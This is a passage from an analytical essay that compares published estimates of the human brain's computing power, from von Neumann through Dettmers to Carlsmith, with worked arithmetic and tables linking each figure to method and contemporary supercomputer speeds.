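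Their first version matched the earlier network's accuracy with about 53,000 adjustable parameters instead of 10 million. They then added branches that simply summed the inputs from their synapses before the small network processed them, which cut the number to 8,104. The smallest version that was still accurate enough had 45 branches and 5,329 parameters.

All of these models use each parameter roughly once per millisecond, in one multiplication and one addition. Counting two operations per parameter per millisecond reproduces Carlsmith's figure for the original network, so it allows a rough comparison. The operation counts in the table come from applying this rule to the parameter counts that Spieler and colleagues report.

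| Model of the neuron | Parameters | Spike score | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Standard network with memory (LSTM) | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Leaky-memory unit | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 1 × 10^8 | 1 × 10^19 |
| Leaky-memory unit with branches | 8,104 | over 0.991 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 |
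| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1 × 10^7 | 1 × 10^18 |
| Point neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^17 |

The estimate for the brain has fallen about two-thousandfold without any change in the biology. The point neuron in the last row does clearly worse than the other models, so dendrites contribute something beyond simple addition. But the smallest adequate model has only about four times as many parameters as the point neuron, which is within the elevenfold limit predicted from the tree argument.

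Both of these models are still expensive next to a synapse-counting estimate, mainly because they process every input every millisecond. About 2,900 of the 5,329 parameters are synaptic weights, which a more economical program would use only when a signal arrived. The other 2,400 or so describe the branches and the memory. If those still need an update every millisecond, the cost is

2,400 × 2 × 1,000 × 10^11 = 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

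An estimate that allowed one operation per signal, with 10^14 synapses and one signal a second, would be about 5,000 times lower. The larger estimate is the best remaining argument for a higher figure, but it assumes that the brain's abilities require millisecond accuracy from each cell and that every cell is as complicated as a layer 5 pyramidal neuron. The second assumption is false for most neurons. On the first, Carlsmith guessed that in many contexts, though not all, the rate of a cell's spikes matters more than their exact timing. A model that only had to get the rate right could take longer time steps.

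The model that needs less computation also has limits. It uses information about which synapses are neighbours, and it performs worse if that information is wrong. It imitates a simulated neuron, not a recorded one. It also leaves out learning, because the simulated neuron's synapses didn't change.

In a follow-up, *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) tested whether complicated neurons are worth the extra parameters and computation. They built networks of these neurons and fixed the number of parameters in each network, so having more neurons meant making each one simpler. The networks had to add two spoken digits or predict the next character of Wikipedia text. On both tasks, networks between the two extremes did better than those with very many simple neurons or a few elaborate ones. On the text task, quadrupling the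 number of parameters moved the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25. The same pattern appeared when they fixed the number of operations instead of parameters.

The result suggests that a brain with complicated neurons may be using its resources well, but it gives no reason to multiply an estimate of the brain's computing power. If complicated units get more done per operation, engineers can build them too, and an engineer who uses only simple units will need more operations because the design is poor.

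Beniaguev's network entered the literature on brain estimates within months of the preprint, when Carlsmith used it to calculate the 2 × 10^21 figure. He called dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires, but he kept his main plausible range at 10^13 to 10^17.

### Human neurons and rat neurons

The simulated neuron came from a rat, so a human one might take more computation to simulate. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, reports that pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex have an average dendritic length of 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* estimated that a human neuron of this type could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at the same time, compared with about 14 in a rat neuron.

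Some of the Jerusalem researchers compared the species more directly in a preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*. They used deep learning to score the complexity of the relation between each neuron's input and output. Human neurons scored significantly higher than rat neurons, mainly because of the area and branching of their dendrites and the number and behaviour of their NMDA receptors. The work appeared in a journal in July 2026. In a press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed that the power of single cells might help to explain human intelligence.

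*Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (2018) reported electrical recordings from human layer 5 cells, the type that Beniaguev and his colleagues simulated in the rat. The outer dendrites of human cells are longer than those of rats but excited the cell body less, even when the dendrites were spiking. Human cells also fired fewer bursts. Greater isolation could let each branch process its inputs independently, or it could mean that much of what happens in a branch never affects the cell's output.

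None of these measurements is in operations per second, and the complexity score can't be converted into them. If the computation needed to imitate a neuron grows in proportion to the length or number of its branches, the human cell needs about twice as much as the rat cell. That difference is small compared with the two-thousandfold difference between two ways of imitating the same rat neuron.

### How much a synapse stores

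Findings about synapses seem to offer another reason to raise the figures. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues examined electron-microscope reconstructions of tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for pairs of synapses that the same axon had made on the same dendrite. The two members of a pair have received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes indicates how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The pairs were very similar. Given how widely synapses vary in size overall, this left room for about 26 distinguishable sizes. Choosing one of 26 possibilities takes

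log2(26) = 4.7 bits.

A synapse that could only be strong or weak would store one bit, but some earlier estimates were higher. According to Carlsmith, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap had already cited evidence for 0.25 bits, one bit, and three to five bits per synapse. Bartol's value was at the top of that range. Carlsmith also notes that Bartol's group presented it as a minimum, so later work could raise it.

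More storage doesn't require more operations, however. When a spike arrives, the computer looks up the synapse's weight and adds it to the neuron's voltage. That is one addition whether the weight has two possible values or 26. A standard 32-bit number can take about four billion values, far more than any of these measurements call for. What increases is memory, and for 10^14 synapses even that is modest:

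10^14 × 4.7 = 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes.

Moravec had allowed one byte for each synapse in 1998, which comes to 100 terabytes, so the new measurement was within his allowance.

The measurement may even make the brain easier for computers to match. Carlsmith took it as part of the evidence that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. Linpack measures speed with 64-bit numbers, and the supercomputer Lux is over a hundred times faster with 4-bit ones. A machine that needs only a few bits per synapse can therefore be far faster than its Linpack speed suggests.

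Bartol's finding could still matter for learning. A synapse with 26 settings may need a more elaborate rule for moving between them than a synapse with two, and a program would have to run that rule. But we can't work out from the number of settings how much computation the rule takes. Carlsmith based his high figure for synapses, 100 operations per signal, mainly on an earlier estimate for modeling how a synapse's current rises and falls and on leaving room for unknowns, rather than on the number of bits a synapse stores.

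### Dettmers's figure of 10^21

The clearest case of an estimate raised because of dendrites is Tim Dettmers's 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*. Dettmers argued that Kurzweil had based his forecasts on the neuroscience of 2005 and never updated them, and that discoveries since then had increased the brain's known computing power by many orders of magnitude. He gave most weight to dendritic spikes. Researchers had known of them for some years, but according to Dettmers it took until 2013 to collect recordings showing that they mattered for processing information. In the visual system, for example, they respond to an object's orientation.

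Dettmers compared a neuron to a convolutional network, the type of program then dominant in image recognition. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and calculates a weighted sum at each position. He based the filters' dimensions on anatomy. He gave a granule cell in the cerebellum a filter of 3 branches by 4 dendrites by 5 time steps. For a Purkinje cell, which is much larger and has perhaps 100,000 synapses, he used 10 by 1,000 by 5.

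His figure for the whole brain comes from the product

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (5 × 50 branches × 5 time steps) = 1.075 × 10^21.

Dettmers's estimate is about 54,000 times Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16. Both used 200 steps per second, but Dettmers assumed 8.6 times as many synapses, then multiplied by 250 for dendritic branches and by 25 for time. Only the factor of 250 comes from dendrites.

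Critics object most to the factor of 250. In the product, every synapse on a neuron interacts separately with every branch of the same neuron. But most synapses aren't on any given branch. A program can add up the synapses on each branch and then combine the branches, so the two numbers should be added together instead of multiplied. The factor of 25 has the same fault, because it pairs each of the last five moments at a synapse with each of the last five on a branch. A simulation would normally keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it once per step. With both corrections, Dettmers's own inputs give

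8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 + 250) = 1.8 × 10^17.

That shows how much of his total came from the way he multiplied, but it is not a new estimate of the brain's computing power. Most synapses also receive no signal at a typical step, so even this figure includes a lot of unnecessary work.

Dettmers's synapse counts also conflict. Early in his post he gives the adult brain about 10 trillion, but his calculation uses 860 trillion because it assigns 10,000 to every neuron, including the 50 billion granule cells, which have 15 each. His time steps don't quite match either. He derived the number five by counting how many video frames, at 30 per second, pass while people recognise an image, then used it in a calculation that runs at 200 steps per second.

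Dettmers considered his figure a lower bound. He had left out signals travelling back from the cell body into the dendrites, processing at the ends of axons, glia, and the effects of neural activity on proteins and genes. He argued that a single cell contains about 10 billion proteins and that some of them change how it responds. One counterargument is that most of this chemistry matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals a cell sends. Some of it is also slow. Dettmers described changes in genes and proteins as suited to demands lasting minutes to hours, and a program that updates something once a minute needs very little computation per second to do so.

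He openly wanted to show that a technological singularity was unlikely this century, and a figure far beyond existing computers helped his case. He had not published a lower figure that he needed to replace, and he explained his reasons in detail, though the timing would suit someone looking for a new target, since supercomputers had passed 10^16 four years earlier. New findings about neurons prompted his estimate but did not determine its size, because nobody had measured anything in a dendrite that required 250 operations instead of one. He was still defending the figure six years later.

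### Neuron counts and firing rates

Using the 2009 count of 86 billion neurons instead of the traditional 100 billion lowers an estimate by 14 percent, which is less than most authors change their figures by rounding. The estimated number of glia also fell. That would matter more to anyone who gave those cells a large share of the brain's computing, but the common estimates based on counting synapses ignore them. Dettmers used the new neuron count and still got the second-highest figure in this section, after the one based on Beniaguev's network. Carlsmith cites the new count but rounds it back up to 100 billion.

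Firing rates have a much larger effect. Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, and Kurzweil's 200 was the most that a synapse could pass, but the average is far lower. Carlsmith reports that recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even these may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's visual cortex are nearly silent.

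The brain's energy supply gives an independent check on average firing rates. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated how much energy each spike uses, compared it with the energy available to the cortex, and arrived at an average of 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron. When he chose every uncertain value to make the energy per spike as low as possible, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. If Lennie is even roughly right, average rates of 100 or 200 are impossible.

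The change is easy to see in a sum that Ralph Merkle published in 1989, alongside his calculation from the retina. He multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second:

10^15 × 10 = 10^16 operations per second.

With Lennie's generous rate, rounded to one, the same sum gives

10^15 × 1 = 10^15,

and with his best estimate of 0.16 it gives 1.6 × 10^14. The second correction takes Merkle's figure close to Moravec's 10^14.

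A lower rate can also cancel out a more complicated synapse. In 2010 the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put the brain at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s or more, using 2.4 × 10^14 synapses and five signals per second. That works out at 50 operations for each signal, most of them to follow the current as it rises and falls over 20 milliseconds. At one signal per second his total becomes

2.4 × 10^14 × 1 × 50 = 1.2 × 10^16,

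almost the same as Merkle's original figure, which had allowed a single operation per signal. The correction applies only to estimates that charge by the signal, not to simulations that update every synapse at fixed intervals.

Authors were slow to use the lower rates. Kurzweil kept his 200 signals per second in 2005, two years after Lennie's paper, and Dettmers used the same number a decade later. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and one firing per second to get 10^15. Carlsmith adopted 0.1 to 1 firings per second in 2020, citing Lennie as a reason. Kurzweil's rate would have made Tegmark's and Carlsmith's synapse-counting figures at least a hundred times higher.

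## The reviews of 2019 and 2020, made after the machines had arrived

By 2019 supercomputers had passed every figure that Moravec and Kurzweil had given for a machine as capable as the human brain. Drexler and Carlsmith then reviewed the question, and their reviews are a fair test of whether estimates follow hardware. When Drexler published in 2019, the fastest machine ran at a little over 10^17 FLOP/s. By the time Carlsmith published in September 2020, Japan's Fugaku had reached about 4 × 10^17. An estimate that kept the brain ahead of the machines would have had to be higher still, but Drexler and Carlsmith both thought that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain.

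### Drexler's comparisons

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published Drexler's review as a chapter of his report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler made a functional estimate, using programs that did a narrow job about as well as people. He compared the share of a computer that each program needs to work at human speed with the share of the brain that would have to be active to do the same job. If the job takes a smaller share of the computer than of the brain, the computer has the greater capacity. He chose a computer speed of 10^15 FLOP/s because Nvidia had sold a machine of about that speed for $150,000 in 2017.

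His vision comparison used Google's Inception network, which could sort pictures into 1,000 categories roughly as well as people. At ten pictures a second, it needed about 10^10 FLOP/s:

10^10 ÷ 10^15 = 10^-5 of the computer.

The visual cortex makes up more than a tenth of the brain. Drexler supposed that 1 percent of it would be enough to pick out the features that Inception picks out:

0.1 × 0.01 = 10^-3 of the brain.

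The second fraction is a hundred times the first, so on these assumptions the $150,000 machine had a hundred times the capacity of a brain. He made similar comparisons for speech and translation. The last column of the table, calculated from his numbers, is the computing power the program needs divided by the share of the brain.

| Task | Program's cost at human speed (FLOP/s) | Assumed share of the brain | Implied brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
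|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 |
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Translating sentences | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |

Drexler concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. He used that machine as a yardstick, and his estimate for the brain itself is a hundredth of its speed or less. He also checked his result against Moravec's estimate of 10^14, which would give the machine a tenfold advantage. Most brain tissue is presumably less active at any moment than a retina in use, and Drexler thought that allowing for this would raise the advantage above a hundredfold.

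Drexler's shares of the brain are guesses, and he invited readers to substitute their own. His conclusion can hold even if the guesses are far off. The brain would need more than 10^15 only if the work Inception does occupied less than a hundred-thousandth of it, or about 860,000 of its 86 billion neurons. Drexler thought a share below a thousandth would be hard to defend.

It is less clear that the program and the brain are doing the same job. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, the summary of his own review, made a similar comparison with a newer image classifier that also cost 10^10 FLOP/s. He pointed out that such programs make mistakes people don't, work from smaller images than the visual cortex receives, and know fewer categories. He therefore assumed that matching human performance would take 10 to 1,000 times as much computing. His middle case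 used a factor of 100, and gave the task between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain:

10^10 × 100 ÷ 10^-3 = 10^15,

or 10^16 with the smaller share. His lowest case came to 10^13 and his highest to 3 × 10^17. He called the inputs "very made-up". Programs with the same running cost had produced middle estimates 100 to 1,000 times higher than Drexler's, entirely because of what the two men assumed about the brain and about the programs' shortcomings. Even so, Carlsmith's highest case was still within Fugaku's reach.

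### How Carlsmith built his range

Carlsmith gave most weight to a synapse-counting estimate, which he extended to cover what happens inside the neuron. For the first part, the lowest and highest values he thought plausible for synapses, signals per second and operations per signal give

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

and

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

The second part is the cost of working out when each neuron fires. It might seem negligible, since synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of at least a thousand. But neurons, unlike synapses on this method, may need updating at every time step. Carlsmith compared three models. The simplest is the on-off rule common in artificial networks, which passes on positive totals and blocks negative ones. At one operation every ten milliseconds it comes to 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. A model by Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing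 patterns of real cells, takes 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10^15 for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the channels in a cell's membrane, takes 120 operations every tenth of a millisecond:

120 × 10,000 × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^17.

He thought this last model was more than the brain's tasks require, and so used 10^17 as his upper figure here too.

The computation needed for learning was harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two cells takes perhaps three to five operations per update. The method engineers use to train most artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal for learning, the same range he allowed for the signal itself. As a check, he noted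 that ordinary signalling uses more than half the neocortex's energy, so learning must use less than half. This is only suggestive, since a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of computation to simulate. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued that the figure should be higher because the brain may adjust its ion channels as it learns, and it has far more ion channels than synapses.

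Carlsmith then judged that the brain's other signals add little to the total, even where they matter to what the brain does. Many are slow, infrequent or aimed at whole groups of cells. A cell that releases the hormone oxytocin, for example, sends out about one packet every few seconds. The allowances for synapses, firing and learning all fall between about 10^13 and 10^17, and adding them together changes the total by less than his rounding, so he kept the same range for the whole brain.

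This sum doesn't depend on how fast computers were in 2020, but at least one other method he surveyed does depend on the computers of the day. AI Impacts had estimated the brain's communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a computer can search a network of linked points, and got 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14. Eight leading supercomputers managed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. Applying that ratio to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If engineers improve computers' arithmetic faster than their communication, the ratio will rise and so will the brain estimate, although the brain hasn't changed. The choice of machine matters too. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100 chip and found the chip at least as good, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less for the brain.

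### Weighing the higher and lower figures

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

He took several arguments for higher figures seriously. Updating every synapse each millisecond would take at least 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. The network that Beniaguev and his colleagues trained to imitate one neuron implied about 10^21. The brain might also track the timing of events more finely than his models allowed, or have more synapses or higher firing rates than he assumed. Some people also expect biology to be extremely complex and efficient, and hard for digital computers to imitate.

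Moravec had put the retina at 10^9 operations per second by assuming that it detects edges and motion. But it also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. By 2020, neural networks could predict the retina's responses to natural images better than many other models, and Carlsmith estimated that such a network for a whole retina would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times the size of the retina, depending on whether one compares volume, number of neurons, energy use or something else. Multiplying Moravec's figure by that range gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain, while multiplying Carlsmith's gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

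This is at least a ten-thousandfold rise in a functional estimate for a single piece of tissue, which counts against the view that only simulation figures have gone up. Part of the rise is justified, because the tissue turned out to do more than Moravec had assumed. But nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large, and Carlsmith was very unsure how they would scale to the million cells that send fibres down the optic nerve. He counted the networks as weak evidence that his range was too low.

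The arguments on the other side were more general. One was Bostrom's point from 1998 that neurons are noisy and redundant, so a program may not have to imitate each one. The brain also has to fit inside a skull, run on little energy and grow from a limited genome, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch. An engineer without those constraints might do the same work with less computing power. Carlsmith also noted that methods like his can overestimate the FLOP/s of a manufactured computer.

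Carlsmith found these arguments more compelling than the ones for higher figures. Apart from the work on Beniaguev's network, he saw little positive evidence that dendrites greatly raise the computing power required. Simple models had some success at predicting when neurons fire, and artificial networks built from very simple units could do complex things. He accepted that nobody could rule out much higher requirements, especially for learning, but he did not think this uncertainty justified making a high figure his best guess.

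His doubts about anything above 10^21 also had some support from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so an ideal computer with the same power supply could erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) = 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

If an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about eight bits, the limit is roughly 10^21 FLOP/s. With the multiplication circuits of real chips, it drops to about 10^19. Matching the brain could take more than this, because a system can in theory do a great deal of computing while erasing very few bits. But several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the requirement is far below the limit. He cites one estimate that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy.

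### Enough and required

Carlsmith compared his estimates to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when you know of only one brick bridge. By counting its bricks, you can learn that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design would need only 20,000. The brain is likewise only one example of a system that does what people do, so the minimum computing power needed could be lower than any of his figures.

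A single working program would prove that 10^15 is enough, but proving that it is required would mean ruling out every possible program that uses less. Carlsmith acknowledged that this asymmetry affects his whole review, and it may account for some of the apparent strength of the arguments for lower figures. Christiano thought the gap between what is enough and what is required might be small for some tasks, because he expected the brain to perform at least a few of them about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources.

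If Carlsmith was only a little over 50 percent confident that 10^15 is enough, he left nearly as much probability for larger requirements, some of them beyond Fugaku. His best guess was well below the speed of the fastest machine, but he did not claim to know that the machines had caught up.

The answer also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that with so much unsettled, people should concentrate on worst-case estimates of the computing needed. That is sensible for someone planning a simulation, who loses years if the hardware is too small. But Carlsmith wanted to judge where neuroscience will probably end up, and a worst-case estimate is a poor guide to that. Had he put the burden of proof on those who want to leave detail out, the same evidence would have given a much higher figure,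 because hardly anyone can yet show that a particular simplification is safe.

### The people behind the low figures

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts but did not try to get a representative sample. He chose people with relevant expertise who were willing to talk. Some were recommended by other interviewees, and some were indirectly connected to him. He said this selection plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower requirements. Several interviewees admitted that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, the tradition a person trained in, or wanting one's own research to be important or tractable.

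The two reviews are not independent either, so their low figures are weaker evidence than two reached separately would be. Carlsmith's review grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, who also suggested the allowance of one operation per signal. Amodei was first author of the paper on the speech system in Drexler's comparison, and Drexler thanked both him and Carlsmith in his acknowledgements. Carlsmith also interviewed Drexler.

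Open Philanthropy commissioned the work because it wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, which affected its grants on AI risk. A low estimate makes that question more urgent, so someone already worried about AI might find one easier to believe. But Carlsmith wrote that even if his best guesses were right, AI systems as capable as the brain would not necessarily arrive soon, since someone still had to create the software.

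Progress in computing may also have lowered the estimates. Drexler could make his comparisons only because deep learning had started to work on affordable machines, and the success of artificial networks was one of Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that simple models of neurons might be enough. In the 1990s neither man could have pointed to a program that recognised objects about as well as people and ran on an affordable machine. The reviews are good evidence against the idea that estimators always raise their figures as computers catch up. But they can't show that estimators ignore progress in computing, because an impressive machine can make the brain look easier to match.

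### Reassessments since 2020

Carlsmith's best evidence for a very high figure has since weakened, because later researchers imitated the same simulated neuron with roughly a two-thousandth of the computing. This lowers the top of the plausible range more than it changes his best guess, which never relied on the earlier, larger network.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, assessed two decades of progress in recording neurons, mapping their connections and modelling them. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, it was the first assessment of the field on this scale in almost 20 years. The overview, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), identifies data, more than hardware or algorithms, as the bottleneck. Nobody has recorded the full brain of any organism at single-neuron resolution.

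This finding doesn't change Carlsmith's range, because *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) defines an emulation as a replica of a brain in physical detail, whereas Carlsmith asked only for a machine that can do the same tasks. But it counts against the suspicion that people keep demanding more computing power to explain why nothing has worked. Zanichelli and colleagues could easily have blamed insufficient hardware for the lack of a working emulation, but they mainly blamed missing measurements.

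They consider it increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully emulate brains of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars or less. The human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, and the Allen Institute thinks emulating it is a few decades away. Emulating a fly's brain could still help settle the estimate for the human brain. Larson told Carlsmith that once someone has a working simulation of a simple nervous system, researchers will know that its level of detail is enough, and can start removing detail to see what the animal's behaviour depends on.

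## The published figures compared by date and by method

Drexler and Carlsmith kept their estimates low after computers had exceeded them, but two reviews by people who had talked to each other can't show whether others did the same. To find out, we need all the published figures, including those from people who wrote only a paragraph or two on the question.

### The remaining estimates

The earliest is by the mathematician John von Neumann, in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). He allowed 10^10 nerve cells, each receiving about 14 distinct impressions per second, and counted each impression as one bit:

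10^10 × 14 = 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second.

Stored over a lifetime of about 2 × 10^9 seconds, this comes to about 10^20 bits, which the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 roadmap lists as his memory estimate. The rate is low because he gave each cell a single stream of input and ignored its thousands of synapses.

Ralph Merkle's sums from synapses and from the retina come from a short article that was mainly about energy. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, asked how much energy a nerve fibre uses to carry an impulse. In an insulated fibre the impulse jumps between gaps about a millimetre apart, and each jump takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules. The brain uses about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 for useful computing:

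10 ÷ (5 × 10^-15) = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. A person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to cross at most 100 synapses while it travels about 100 millimetres. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so each jump corresponds to one synapse operation. The result is a fifth of his synapse count of 10^16 and seven orders of magnitude below the limit of about 2 × 10^22 that Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016, also from the brain's energy supply. Sandberg used the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit, while Merkle used the energy that a real impulse takes.

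Several other authors multiplied synapses by signals. The chip designer Carver Mead gave 10^16 "complex operations" per second in 1990, but his stated inputs, 10^16 synapses and ten pulses per second, multiply to 10^17, and Carlsmith suspects an error. In 1996 Robert Freitas, who writes on nanotechnology, multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses and ten firings per second to get 10^14 bits per second. He then divided by 64, the number of bits in a supercomputer's word, to get about one teraflop, or 10^12 FLOP/s. Nagle had also divided Moravec's figure by 64 in 1990. Rahul Sarpeshkar's 1997 inputs, 2.4 × 10^14 synapses and 7.5 signals per second, multiply to 1.8 × 10^15. In 2005 Alan Dix multiplied 10^10 neurons by 10,000 synapses each and 100 cycles per second to get 10^16. A. Malickas gave a range of 10^15 to 10^18.

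In 2012, Nuno Martins and colleagues made a more careful estimate, calculating rates separately for different types of neuron in different regions. They got 4.3 × 10^15 signals per second for the whole brain, which at about 13 bits per signal comes to 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second. Carlsmith points out that the simpler estimates use nearly the same reasoning and differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. If that reasoning is wrong, none of them is a good guide, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

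Two authors included molecules in their estimates. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2002 that the brain's processors might include its proteins as well as its neurons. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, Thagard multiplies a billion by 100 billion and gets 10^17, though the product is 10^20. Carlsmith gives Thagard's final estimate as 10^21 calculations per second, and the roadmap gives it as 10^23. In 2006 the physicist Jack Tuszynski based an estimate on microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. He treated the states of their building blocks as bits that can switch within nanoseconds. Carlsmith reports Tuszynski's result as 10^21 FLOP/s and the roadmap as 10^28, and neither list explains the discrepancy. Carlsmith left microtubules out of his own estimate.

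Eugene Izhikevich's figure came from running a simulation. In 2005 he simulated 10^11 simple neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors of 3 gigahertz, and one second of brain activity took 4.2 million seconds, or about seven weeks. He estimated that a real-time version would need a million processors at 384 gigahertz each, or 3.8 × 10^17 processor cycles per second. That is close to what his own run implies:

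27 × 3 × 10^9 × 4.2 × 10^6 = 3.4 × 10^17.

The communication estimate that Carlsmith cites comes from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, which multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per second to estimate the brain's traffic. The best machine of November 2014 was already just within the resulting range. AI Impacts called this a "relatively independent complement" to estimates of computing power. It measured a different property of computers, but it calculated the brain's figure as Merkle and Tegmark did, by multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates.

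### The whole record

The table leaves out repeats of earlier calculations, such as Kurzweil's 10^14 in 2024, along with figures that authors only recalled later, undated estimates, and theoretical limits such as Sandberg's. Where Carlsmith and the roadmap give different numbers, it uses Carlsmith's. It includes three of the roadmap's many levels of detail, the ones that workshop participants favoured. The last column gives the power of ten that the fastest computer had passed, and the entries before 1993 are approximate.

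| Year | Author | Figure per second | Unit | Method | Fastest machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | von Neumann | 1.4 × 10^11 | bits | neuron-counting | 10^4 |
| 1976 | Moravec | 10^12 | instructions | functional | 10^8 |
| 1988 | Moravec | 10^13 | instructions | functional | 10^9 |
| 1989 | Merkle | 10^12 to 10^14 | additions | functional | 10^9 |
| 1989 | Merkle | 10^16 | synapse operations | synapse-counting | 10^9 |
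| 1989 | Merkle | 2 × 10^15 | impulse jumps | energy | 10^9 |
| 1990 | Mead | 10^16 | operations | synapse-counting | 10^10 |
| 1996 | Freitas | 10^12 | FLOP | synapse-counting | 10^11 |
| 1997 | Sarpeshkar | 1.8 × 10^15 | synapse operations | synapse-counting | 10^12 |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 10^17 | bits | synapse-counting | 10^12 |
| 1998 | Moravec | 10^14 | instructions | functional | 10^12 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | calculations | synapse-counting | 10^12 |
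| 2002 | Thagard | 10^21 | calculations | molecules | 10^13 |
| 2005 | Dix | 10^16 | synapse operations | synapse-counting | 10^14 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 10^14 to 10^15 | calculations | functional | 10^14 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 10^19 | calculations | emulation | 10^14 |
| 2005 | Bostrom | 10^14 | operations | functional | 10^14 |
| 2005 | Bostrom | 2 × 10^19 | FLOP | emulation | 10^14 |
| 2005 | Izhikevich | 3.8 × 10^17 | processor cycles | emulation | 10^14 |
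| 2006 | Markram | 2.2 × 10^19 | FLOP | emulation | 10^14 |
| 2006 | Tuszynski | 10^21 | FLOP | molecules | 10^14 |
| 2007 | Malickas | 10^15 to 10^18 | synapse operations | synapse-counting | 10^14 |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 | FLOP | emulation | 10^15 |
| 2009 | Modha (March) | 3.8 × 10^16 | operations | emulation | 10^15 |
| 2009 | Modha (November) | 10^18 | FLOP | emulation | 10^15 |
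| 2010 | Sarpeshkar | 6 × 10^16 | FLOP | synapse-counting | 10^15 |
| 2012 | Martins and colleagues | 5.5 × 10^16 | bits | synapse-counting | 10^16 |
| 2012 | Markram | 10^18 | FLOP | emulation | 10^16 |
| 2012 | Kurzweil | 10^14 | calculations | functional | 10^16 |
| 2015 | Dettmers | 10^21 | FLOP | synapse-counting | 10^16 |
| 2015 | AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | FLOP | communication | 10^16 |
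| 2017 | Tegmark | 10^15 | FLOP | synapse-counting | 10^16 |
| 2018 | Markram | 4 × 10^29 | FLOP | emulation | 10^17 |
| 2019 | Drexler | 10^12 to 10^13 | FLOP | functional | 10^17 |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 | FLOP | synapse-counting | 10^17 |
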